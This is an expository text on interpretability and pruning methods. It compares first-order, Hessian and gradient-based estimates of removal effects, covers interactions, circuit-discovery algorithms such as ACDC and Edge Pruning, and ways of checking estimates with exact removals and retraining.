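On the John and Mary task, splitting the change removed most of the error in three of the four models. On Pythia-410M, where a single correction had raised the error to 47.5%, five steps brought it slightly below the first-order error. Splitting the change helped much less on factual prompts.

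The remaining errors are hard to explain as Taylor errors. If the error on Pythia-410M had shrunk in proportion to 1/K², five steps would have reduced it from 47.5% to about 2%. Integrated gradients for a single head should also approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on the same task the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. For Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, both methods have errors of about 40%, differing by only 0.1 percentage points.

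The estimates and the exact measurements may have been for slightly different interventions. This is more likely than a very steep stretch between sampling points, which could make both methods wrong but rarely by the same amount. If the interventions did differ, much of the large first-order error on factual prompts isn't due to curvature, and no number of steps would remove that part.

Hessian steps also have little advantage over gradients when both use the same compute. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per Hessian step, so five steps take as much compute as ten gradients. In that comparison, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine combinations of model and task, and Hessian steps won the other two by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. Zhang and Wang also report that five Hessian steps beat 35 gradients on Pythia-410M with less than a third of the compute. But ten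 gradients also did better than 35 there, so 35 gradients was a poor baseline.

For a smooth metric, well-placed gradients should need less computation than Hessian steps to reach the same accuracy. In the two-neuron example, two backward passes give −0.073 with one Hessian step and −0.112 with two midpoint gradients. Four backward passes give −0.102 with two Hessian steps and −0.116 with four midpoint gradients. For the same number of backward passes, the leading error term for midpoint gradients is one sixteenth of that for Hessian steps, and midpoint gradients don't need second derivatives.

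Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because computing ten gradients for each of its 1,024 heads takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. By the same count, five separate Hessian steps per head would also take 10,240 backward passes. Measuring every head exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes, so Hessian steps save time only if the heads share one Hessian-vector product, which brings in interactions between heads.

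## Removing many components together

When heads share a Hessian-vector product, the result includes their interactions, which distort the estimate for removing a single head. But pruning a network or extracting a circuit removes thousands of components together, so their interactions are part of the effect. In the two-neuron example, removing h1 or h2 alone lowers M by 0.117, so the two exact effects add up to −0.234. Removing both lowers M by 0.982, more than four times as much, because either neuron alone can keep M near its ceiling.

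### Interaction terms

For a set of components, the second-order expansion is

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ Σ (gᵢᵀδᵢ + ½·δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ) + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ,

where the first sum runs over components and the second over pairs. Hᵢⱼ holds the off-diagonal Hessian entries for that pair. A list of single effects, however accurate, contains nothing about the second sum.

| Removing both neurons | Change in M |
|---|---|
| Sum of first-order scores | −0.073 |
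| With each neuron's own curvature | −0.147 |
| With the interaction term as well | −0.220 |
| Sum of exact single effects | −0.234 |
| Exact joint effect | −0.982 |

The full quadratic estimate still misses more than three quarters of the effect because it measures the interaction at the intact network, where M is almost flat. The interaction term there is −0.073, but the true interaction is −0.748. Moving both neurons gradually to zero would give the right total, but only for this pair.

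Interactions can also make the joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects. In the earlier product of two activations, removing either one does as much damage as removing both. The same is true of two heads that are each useless without the other.

Small interactions can matter because there are many more pairs than components. If 100 components each have an effect of −0.01 and each pair has an interaction of −0.001, the single effects add up to −1 and the 4,950 interactions to −4.95. Interactions of mixed sign would partly cancel.

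Zhang and Wang say that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components. Fewer are enough if every component has a gate, because one product then gives the total for a chosen set, and one product per component gives every pair. The number of possible sets is a bigger obstacle, since there are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

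### Adjusting the weights that remain

Le Cun and colleagues dropped the interaction terms from Optimal Brain Damage. Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps them and uses them to repair some of the damage. At a minimum of the loss, a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by about ½·δᵀHδ. Deleting weight k fixes one entry of δ at −wₖ and leaves the others free, so the method chooses the values that minimise the damage:

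δ = −(wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ)·H⁻¹eₖ,

where eₖ is a vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The loss then rises by ½·wₖ²/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ, which is the weight's new score. If H is diagonal, this equals the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage and the other weights don't change.

Suppose two weights of size 1 receive nearly the same input. Their diagonal entries in H are 1 and their off-diagonal entry is 0.9. A third weight of size 0.6 has a diagonal entry of 1 and doesn't interact with them. Optimal Brain Damage scores the three weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0.18 and deletes the third. Optimal Brain Surgeon scores them 0.095, 0.095 and 0.18. It deletes one of the first two and raises the other from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for most of the loss. Deleting the raised weight next would increase the loss by 1.8, although its original score was 0.095, so the original scores can't be used to choose the second deletion.

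Adjusting the other weights suits pruning, which only has to preserve performance. Interpretability researchers can't adjust them, because the resulting circuit would no longer be part of the model they want to explain.

### How a ranking can empty a layer

Some researchers prune networks before training, to save computation during training as well as afterwards. SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr published in 2019, scores every weight of an untrained network by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network at once. When it removes a very large share, it can empty an entire layer and leave the network untrainable, even though it could have removed weights from other layers instead.

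*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka et al., 2020) traced this layer collapse to a conservation law. Each weight w has the score w·∂R/∂w, where R is any single number computed from the network's outputs, such as the loss. This is the first-order score for deletion with its sign reversed. Under the law, the scores of all the weights entering a hidden neuron, including its bias, have the same sum as the scores of the weights leaving it. The law holds for activation functions with φ(z) = φ′(z)·z, such as ReLU.

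The proof takes one line. If the neuron's summed input is z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b and its output is h = φ(z), the incoming scores add up to

Σwᵢxᵢ·∂R/∂z + b·∂R/∂z = z·∂R/∂z = z·φ′(z)·∂R/∂h = h·∂R/∂h,

and the outgoing scores also add up to h·∂R/∂h, as shown earlier for neurons and their outgoing weights. Applying this neuron by neuron shows that in a fully connected network without biases, every layer has the same total score. A layer with a hundred times as many weights therefore has an average score a hundred times lower.

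A network with one input, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output has three layers of weights, containing 100, 10,000 and 100 weights. If the scores in each layer sum to 1 and are equal within the layer, each weight scores 0.0001 in the middle layer and 0.01 in the other two. Keeping only the 200 highest-scoring weights then removes the whole middle layer and cuts every path from input to output, although three weights would be enough to keep one path open. Each middle weight's low score may still be accurate for removing that weight alone, because the other 9,999 would remain.

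Because SNIP takes absolute values, the law doesn't hold exactly for its scores. But Tanaka and colleagues found that in a VGG-19 network, the average SNIP score of a layer was still roughly inversely proportional to the layer's size, and SNIP pruned the largest layers most heavily.

Recomputing the scores between rounds of removal helps prevent collapse. Once pruning has reduced the middle layer to 100 weights, all three layers are the same size and have the same average score. Tanaka and colleagues' method, SynFlow, recomputes scores this way and also ensures they are always positive. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, adds up the outputs to get R, and scores each weight by w·∂R/∂w. Because every layer has the same total score, a round can't empty a layer if the scores of the weights it removes add up to less than that total.

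SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds and uses no training data. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, it consistently gave better accuracy than SNIP once pruning had made the network more than about 32 times smaller. With milder pruning, SNIP sometimes did better. Repeated scoring helped SNIP too, but only delayed the collapse. Without data, SynFlow's scores can't estimate a change in the loss, so its advantage under heavy pruning suggests that keeping the layers connected matters more there than accurately estimating each weight's effect on the loss.

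### Self-repair

In language models, later layers can change what they do after an earlier layer is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token with its total effect, which they measured by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

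They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because a removal can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and the two were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. In one example, after they removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the preferred token than before. Many later MLP layers, which normally lowered that token's logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would have been an obvious explanation for these changes.

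This differs from the redundancy in the two-neuron example, where h2 keeps the same value after h1 is gone. Here the backup component changes its own output. Whether a gradient includes that change depends on how the backup responds. Suppose a main head contributes m = 3 to the logit difference, and a later backup head adds an amount that depends on m:

| | Backup switches on | Backup responds gradually |
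|---|---|---|
| Backup's contribution | max(0, 2 − m) | 2 − 0.5m |
| First-order score of the main head | −3 | −1.5 |
| Exact effect of removing the main head | −1 | −1.5 |
| Exact effect of removing the backup | 0 | −0.5 |
| Exact effect of removing both | −3 | −3.5 |

The gradient includes every later component's response to a *small* change, so it correctly accounts for the gradual backup but misses the one that switches on only when m falls below 2. In that case, the first-order score is a poor estimate of the effect of removing the main head alone. But the first-order scores of the two heads, −3 and 0, add up to the exact effect of removing both, while the exact single effects add up to only −1. Both methods give the backup a score of 0 while the main head is present, although removing the backup once the main head is gone lowers the logit difference by 2.

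Gradual responses seem to be common even when no components are removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. The correction varied roughly linearly with the previous layer's contribution, so a gradient should include much of it.

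Even so, adding up the scores of two such layers gives the wrong joint effect. Suppose one layer adds 1 to the metric and the next responds by subtracting 0.3. Removing the first lowers the metric by 0.7, and removing the second raises it by 0.3. Adding these effects predicts a drop of 0.4, but removing both layers lowers the metric by 0.7. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this correction in GPT-2. Many circuit studies use GPT-2, so they may underestimate how strongly neighbouring layers interact in newer models.

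### ACDC's greedy search

One way to take interactions into account is to measure each removal in a network from which earlier removals have already taken components. ACDC, the circuit-finding algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, does this for edges:

1. Start with the full model as the circuit, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the components from the output back towards the input.
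3. For each edge that enters a component, temporarily replace what it carries with the value from the contrasting prompt.
4. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's.
5. If the increase is less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

Suppose we apply this procedure to the two neurons, using the fall in M instead of the KL divergence and a threshold of 0.2. Removing h1 lowers M by 0.117, so we remove it. Removing h2 as well would lower M by another 0.865, so we keep h2. If we instead applied the same threshold to the effect of removing each neuron alone, we would remove both.

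If the search tests h2 first, it keeps h1 instead. With backup heads, the order can affect the explanation as well. In the example where the backup switches on, a search with a threshold of 1.5 on the fall in the logit difference removes the main head if it tests that head first, because the backup makes up for most of the loss. The remaining circuit then relies on the backup, which contributes nothing in the intact model. ACDC works from output to input, so it tests the later backup first, removes it because the logit difference doesn't fall, and then keeps the main head. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order of testing the edges into a component changed the results.

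Greedy search has other weaknesses. ACDC never restores an edge after removing it, and many increases just below τ can add up to a large one. It can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric on the John and Mary task, ACDC didn't recover the heads that lower it, because removing them improves the metric. With KL divergence, it recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. Like other exact methods, ACDC is slow in large models.

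### Learning the whole set with Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, object that edge attribution patching ignores how an edge's importance depends on which other edges are present. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a gate between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the gates together to learn which edges to keep. At 1, the receiving component gets the sender's current output; at 0, it gets the sender's output on the contrasting prompt; in between, it gets a mixture. Gradient descent adjusts the gates, but not the model's weights, to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, the method rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

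The values of these gates change, whereas Mozer and Smolensky's gates stayed at 1, so each gate's gradient depends on the current values of the others. In the two-neuron example, closing h1's gate raises the derivative for h2's gate from 0.037 to 0.271, which makes the method less likely to close both.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on GPT-2 small, using a version of the John and Mary task with 30 sentence templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the running time on one graphics card.

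| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 (21 s) | 3.66 (43 s) | 3.78 (12,260 s) |
| ACDC | 0.92 (18,783 s) | 0.88 (40,759 s) | not run |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (2,756 s) | 0.22 (2,931 s) | 0.20 (3,042 s) |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge attribution patching did much worse, and more examples didn't help, so noise from a small sample can't explain the result. The method was still more than a hundred times faster than Edge Pruning on 200 examples. Edge Pruning's running time barely grows with the number of examples because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed.

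The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from interactions. Edge Pruning trains its gates on KL divergence, the same measure used in the table, although the test used separate examples. Plain edge attribution patching can't use that metric, and it makes linear approximation errors that ACDC avoids. The gap between ACDC and Edge Pruning is better evidence for searching over whole sets, since both use KL divergence and neither relies on a linear estimate of a full removal. On a single-template version of the task, where interactions may matter less, the methods were close unless they removed a very large share of the edges.

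Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model with 3.9 million edges. On a task with true-or-false expressions, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87.25% of questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Training the gates took 32 graphics cards, partly because the method has to store every component's output separately.

### Parameter decomposition

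The methods so far remove parts defined by the architecture, such as heads and edges, but a single computation may be spread over many of these parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead split a network's weights into a sum of learned components, each of which can span several layers. They trained the components to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to reproduce the network's output on any given input with only a few active.

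Choosing those few means deciding which components can be removed together, and an exact test would require a forward pass for every combination. Braun and colleagues instead used first-order attribution scores, which gave Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition its name. For each batch of inputs, the method kept the highest-scoring components and trained their sum to match the full network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three small artificial networks, up to small errors, but often needed extensive tuning. Braun and colleagues suspected that the gradient scores were one reason. They considered the scores reasonable approximations in general, but unreliable when gradients are small, as with a saturated softmax.

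Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) were more critical, writing in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that gradient attributions are often poor approximations of true causal importance. They cited Syed and colleagues, whose results support this for the sizes of individual effects but not for recovering known circuits. They didn't test the attributions separately. Their new method replaced the attributions, but it also used simpler components and no longer fixed the number of active ones in advance, so its better results on small artificial networks don't show how much the gradient scores had hurt the earlier method.

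The new method trains a small function to predict each component's importance g, between 0 and 1, on each input. It multiplies every component by a random number between g and 1, and trains the result to match the original output while penalising high values of g. A component can therefore have an importance of 0 only if the output still matches the original when that component is partly or fully removed along with random removals of others. If both neurons in the two-neuron example had g = 0, both multipliers would fall below 0.25 in one draw in 16, lowering M from 0.98 to less than 0.64. Training would then raise at least one of the two importances.

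Random draws are unlikely to find a harmful combination of many components. Ten multipliers all fall below 0.25 only about once in a million draws. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a search that uses gradient ascent to find the multipliers that change the output most. It also requires every partial combination of removals to preserve the output, not just the removal of all unimportant components together. Otherwise, two components with large opposite effects could both count as unimportant because removing both changes nothing.

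Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 components in total and an average of 205 at each token position. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of these components still destroy the model's output. They want the method to withstand stronger searches, but they doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a long enough search can exploit random interference from many inactive components.

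They still use gradient attributions to graph how the components influence one another on a given input, but warn that these attributions underestimate influences that pass through a saturated softmax.

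## Checking and correcting estimates with a few exact removals

When it is impractical to measure the exact effect of removing every component, a researcher can still measure it for some. The usual procedure is to score all components, sort them by the absolute value of the score and measure the highest ones exactly. This exposes false positives (unimportant components with high scores) but not false negatives (important components with low scores).

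### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues judge a scoring method by its "cost of verified recall". This is the number of forward passes needed to compute the scores and then measure components exactly, in order of score, until the K components with the largest exact effects have all been measured. With a perfect ranking, only K components need to be measured.

A single false negative can largely determine how many measurements are needed, as with the GPT-2 head that ranked seventh by exact effect but 27th by score. Finding the top six heads takes at most 20 measurements per prompt, while finding the top seven takes 27. Calculating this number requires the exact effects of all components, so researchers can use it to compare methods but not to decide when to stop measuring.

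Kramár and colleagues compared the first-order score with four methods that don't use gradients:

- brute force, which measures components in random order;
- random subsets, which patches many random sets of components and compares the sets that contain a given component with those that don't;
- blocks, which patches fixed groups and then measures the members of the most influential groups first;
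- a hierarchy of blocks within blocks.

Grouping works very well if few components matter. If only one of 14,336 neurons had any effect, a hierarchy that splits each group into three would find it in about 27 passes (three at each of nine levels). In a real model, many neurons have effects, and effects of opposite sign can cancel within a group.

On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the first-order score clearly outperformed all four alternatives, and AtP\*'s repairs for saturated attention and cancelling paths further reduced the compute needed. The remaining false negatives were a small minority of the important components. The score was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, so it doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts. However, Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for why AtP\* did notably worse on the John and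 Mary task when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run, the direction Nanda prefers.

### Bounding the largest effect missed

Random subsets are more useful as a check on what the scores missed. After measuring the highest-scoring components, Kramár and colleagues estimate the effects of all the others together:

1. Choose a random set that contains each component with a small probability p, and a random pair of prompts.
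2. Patch the whole set at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat many times.
4. For each component, subtract the average change for sets without it from the average change for sets with it.

This assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of patching a set is the sum of its members' separate effects. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with the others. In the earlier example, 100 components each have an effect of −0.01, with an interaction of −0.001 between each pair. A component's interactions add up to −0.099, so its estimated effect is −0.013 if p is 3% and −0.011 if p is 1%. Kramár and colleagues used these two values of p because larger ones did worse.

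The estimates are noisy, so the next step is to bound how large a missed effect could be. For one component, the bound at 99% confidence is roughly the size of its estimate plus 2.3 standard errors. An estimate of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.004 gives a bound of about 0.014. The overall bound is the largest of these over all the unmeasured components. It needs no correction for the number of components, because it fails only if the component with the largest true effect exceeds its own bound, which happens at most 1% of the time.

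In one test, a large false negative lay outside the 1,024 highest scores, and the bound reached the false negative's true size fairly early. In another test, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as more samples were added. The method is especially efficient for a large set of prompts because each random subset uses only one pair, whereas measuring each of 1,024 components on 100 pairs takes 102,400 forward passes.

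The guarantee relies on additivity and on the measured changes being roughly normally distributed. It also applies only to a component's average effect over the prompts, so a component that matters on only one prompt, or helps on some and hurts on others, can still go unnoticed.

### Correcting only the doubtful scores

A researcher can also start with the scores most likely to be wrong, rather than the highest ones. Zhang and Wang compute every first-order score, then add the curvature term only for components whose reliability score R (the relative size of that term) exceeds a threshold. For GPT-2's attention heads on the John and Mary task, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation. Choosing heads at random worked much less well.

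A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting the flagged scores reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively. These figures may understate the benefit, since correcting a few of the worst scores barely changes the median.

The savings are doubtful, however, because computing R takes the same Hessian-vector product as the correction. Once a researcher knows R for every component, adding every correction takes no further passes. The 28% therefore can't include the compute needed to decide which heads to flag. Zhang and Wang's time estimate for GPT-2's edges also omits this step. Scoring the edges took 1.6 seconds and correcting all of them took 5.8. They put selective correction at about 1.9 seconds, which is the scoring time plus 7% of the difference. Flagging would save compute if R came from a rough shared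 calculation and the correction needed more work, such as several Hessian steps.

R is also a fairly weak detector. In the Pythia-410M test, it caught 89% of the bad scores (those wrong by more than 50%), but only 36% of the scores it flagged were bad. Its AUC was 0.70, meaning that a bad score had a higher R than a more accurate one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AUC rose above 0.97 when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest displacements or the smallest effects, so most of the misrankings involve components that hardly matter.

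Removing a flagged component and measuring the effect usually corrects its estimate better than adding the curvature term. The curvature term moved the underrated GPT-2 head only from 27th to 12th place, while removing the head would have given its exact effect with one forward pass per prompt.

### Learning the error from a sample

Measuring a component exactly also shows how wrong its score was. Zhang and colleagues use these errors to correct the scores of components they haven't measured. Their method, Guided-AP (October 2026), relies on two patterns: the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt, and a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task.

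For a single prompt and a layer of 14,336 neurons, the procedure with a budget of 256 measurements is:

1. Sort the neurons by the absolute value of their scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total.
3. Find the median error of this sample and add it to the score of every unmeasured neuron.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the highest-scoring neurons that remain.

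Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors (exact effect minus score) of 0.03, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 and −0.01, whose absolute values add up to 0.14. If the sample's median error is 0.03, adding it to each score changes the errors to 0, 0, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04, and the total falls to 0.07.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same computing time to measure the highest-scoring neurons. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's error was 17% lower on the John and Mary task, 26% lower on factual prompts and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. On Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 11–24% lower.

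The errors were small even before correction. On 30 John and Mary prompts, the correction reduced the total error from 1.29% of the total effect to 0.95%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in a layer, so the correction matters mainly to researchers who need accurate values for the rest. Part of the shared error comes from rounding. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with a more precise final step and kept the same corrections, the gains on Gemma fell to 10–23%. The gains returned to 16–25% when they also made the sample measurements more precise.

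The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the highest-scoring neurons nearly doubled the total error on two of the three Gemma tasks, compared with making no correction. Using the median also matters, because a few neurons have very large errors. On the John and Mary task, correcting by the sample's mean error gave a gain of only 5%.

To correct average scores over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts. They then added each measured head's average error to its average score on 100 new prompts, where the method made no exact measurements. On factual prompts, this cut the error in the estimated average effects by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, although the calibration measured only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively. Using the 1,600 measurements directly as estimates of the average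 effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the scores.

The same method raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the John and Mary task. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' scores were high, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. For example, if a head's average error is 0.02 but the estimate from the calibration prompts is 0.05, subtracting that estimate leaves an error of −0.03, which is larger in magnitude than the original. On subject-verb agreement, neither model showed a reliable improvement.

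Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute used in calibration. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same compute to measure the highest-scoring heads was better in every setting.

Past errors can also guide the choice of which heads to measure, based on the size of the errors regardless of sign. A head with an error of +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half has an average error of zero, so an average correction wouldn't help, but the head is well worth measuring on each prompt. In projections for 10,000 prompts with 16 measurements on each, choosing heads this way lowered the error by 12% for Qwen3-8B on the John and Mary task. It raised the error by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, and by about a fifth for both models on factual prompts.

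### Edge attribution patching followed by ACDC

Circuit discovery can combine fast approximate scores with exact tests in a similar way. The first-order scores from edge attribution patching matched exact patching poorly, so Syed and colleagues tried using them only to narrow down the edges before running ACDC on the rest. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so keeping the 1,000 with the highest scores would leave ACDC at most 1,000 to test. ACDC also accounts for some interactions that the scores miss.

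The combination recovered the known circuit better than edge attribution patching alone on the docstring task, the only one they tried, and they recommend it for future work. They didn't compare it with ACDC alone in this experiment.

The second step can remove false positives but can't restore an edge that the first step discarded. For example, plain edge attribution patching missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP on subject-verb agreement, and the second step would not recover it. The first step should therefore keep many more edges than the final circuit is likely to contain.

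### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher wants to study the neurons of Gemma-2-9B on the John and Mary task with 100 pairs of prompts. The model has 42 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 602,112 in total. Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on three of these layers with one graphics card. The table extends their measurements to all 42 layers, assuming the other 39 behave similarly.

| Method | Total error | Time for 100 pairs |
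|---|---|---|
| First-order scores only | 1.47% | 20 minutes |
| Measure the highest-scoring neurons | 1.29% | 3.0 hours |
| Add the curvature term to the 256 highest scores per layer | 1.32% | 22 hours |
| Guided-AP, 256 measurements per layer | 0.95% | 3.1 hours |
| Measure every neuron | 0 | 146 hours |

The curvature correction is a poor choice here because it takes seven times as long as measuring the highest-scoring neurons and leaves a slightly larger error. If the researcher needs a value for every neuron, Guided-AP is the best use of three hours. With only 100 pairs, learning errors across prompts is unlikely to help.

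Finding the most important neurons takes much less time. One exact measurement takes about 0.009 seconds, so measuring the 1,024 highest-scoring neurons in the whole model on all 100 pairs takes about 15 minutes. The researcher can then remove random subsets to look for neurons that the scores missed. If measuring a subset takes the same time as measuring one neuron, 10,000 subsets take about a minute and a half. With p at 1%, each subset contains about 6,000 neurons and each neuron appears in about 100 subsets.

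Whether 10,000 subsets are enough depends on the noise. Suppose the logit difference varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each neuron's estimate then has a standard error of about 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The largest of 600,000 estimates will be about five standard errors by chance alone, and 99% confidence adds another 2.3 standard errors. The bound would be about 0.37 even if no effects were missing from the scores.

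That bound is too loose if the researcher cares about effects of 0.1. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of subsets, so reaching 0.1 would take about 130,000 subsets, or nearly 20 minutes. This assumes that the effects are still close enough to additive when 6,000 neurons change at once. The scores, the exact measurements and the subsets would together take about an hour, compared with six days for measuring every neuron.

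## Whether better removal estimates give better pruned networks and circuits

Accurate estimates of removal effects are useful only if they help produce a small network that works well, usually after further training, or identify a small set of components that together account for a behaviour. A score can accurately predict the effect of removing any single component and still be a poor guide to finding such a network or circuit.

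### Error before and after retraining

Laurent and colleagues retrained their pruned networks with the original training settings. The table gives the rise in error on held-out images, in percentage points, for the best settings of two of their criteria.

| Network | Weight size, before retraining | Weight size, after | Linear score, before retraining | Linear score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
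| Small network, MNIST | 72.1 | 2.4 | 16.4 | 1.9 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 0.2 | 5.9 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.1 | 0.2 | 26.8 | 0.1 |

On VGG11, the linear score's advantage over weight size shrank from 50 points to half a point. On both CIFAR-10 networks, one epoch of retraining erased the difference in training loss between the quadratic criterion and weight size.

Across all runs, the rank correlation between the change in loss at pruning and the error after retraining was 0.67 on MNIST, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for ResNet-18. Trying nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty during retraining didn't raise it. The low values are partly due to how little the error varied, since the best results of all four criteria on each CIFAR-10 network were within half a point of each other.

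The choice of weights still mattered. When Laurent and colleagues removed weights at random, the MNIST network had an error of 47% after retraining, and the CIFAR-10 networks never did better than chance. So a criterion has to avoid disastrous removals, but in these experiments retraining made up for most of the remaining differences in quality. The amount of pruning also mattered. VGG11 recovered its original accuracy with 89.3% of its weights removed, but with 98.6% removed it did no better than chance under any criterion.

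A likely reason for the weak correlation is that a removal effect measures damage before retraining. Deleting a neuron that always outputs 2 may raise the loss a lot, but retraining can fix this by adjusting a few biases. Deleting a neuron that carries information found nowhere else may raise the loss less at first but be much harder to fix by retraining.

### Testing the oracle itself

Laurent's result leaves open whether a perfect score would have done better. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) addressed this by measuring the loss of pruned networks directly instead of using scores. Their oracle is the whole set of removals that leaves the training loss lowest, whereas Molchanov and colleagues' oracle ranks single removals. They pruned and retrained about 37,000 networks and compared the loss just after pruning with the final test accuracy. If the oracle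 is a good guide, lower loss should go with higher accuracy, giving a clearly negative Kendall correlation.

They started with a digit classifier that has only ten filters in each layer. There are 252 ways to remove half of the filters from one layer, few enough to try them all. The table gives the correlations for pruning a single layer.

| Share of filters removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
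|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 80% | +0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

The oracle works here as long as pruning is mild. When Feng and colleagues removed half the filters from all three layers, the correlation was only −0.14. It also weakened when they used harder images or made the network wider or deeper.

Larger networks have too many possible prunings to try them all, so the study sampled random ones that removed half the filters from most layers. The correlations were 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For VGG-19, 71% of the sampled prunings ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss.

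These results are weaker evidence against the oracle than they seem, because nearly all random prunings of a large network are bad. The clearest case is a vision transformer that Feng and colleagues pruned in ten random ways. The training losses after pruning were all between 6.98 and 7.07. A network that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of ln 1000, or 6.91. All ten networks were doing no better than uniform guessing, so the tiny differences between their losses could hardly predict which would recover best. The goal of a good pruning method is to find sets whose removal leaves the loss far lower, and a random sample would almost never contain one. Laurent's networks are more relevant in this respect, because the weights to remove were selected using pruning criteria, but the correlation was weak there as well.

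Feng and colleagues also tested two scores on a ResNet-50, again with random prunings. The correlation with final accuracy was −0.006 for the size of the removed weights and 0.046 for their first-order Taylor score. Neither value differs significantly from zero (p = 0.91 and 0.39), so the signs don't support the paper's conclusion that weight size correlates with accuracy in the expected direction and the Taylor score in the wrong one. They also pruned the same network in five rounds, retraining after each, and the loss after a round was never a reliable guide to the final result.

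Accuracy after the first 10% of retraining was a much better guide and correlated strongly with accuracy after full retraining. This suggests using a score to find several reasonable candidates, retraining each briefly and continuing with the best.

### Pruning without retraining

If nobody retrains the network, the "before retraining" columns in Laurent's table are the final results. The loss just after pruning is then close to what the user cares about, so good removal estimates are very valuable. Feng and colleagues accept this, and point to SparseGPT, which prunes language models without retraining them, as a case where a criterion based on the Taylor expansion outperforms weight size.

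The CIFAR-10 result may not carry over to large language models, because many methods for pruning them skip retraining or keep it short to save compute. One epoch of retraining on CIFAR-10 covered every training image, while a pruned language model is usually retrained on only a tiny fraction of its original training text, so much of a good score's advantage could remain.

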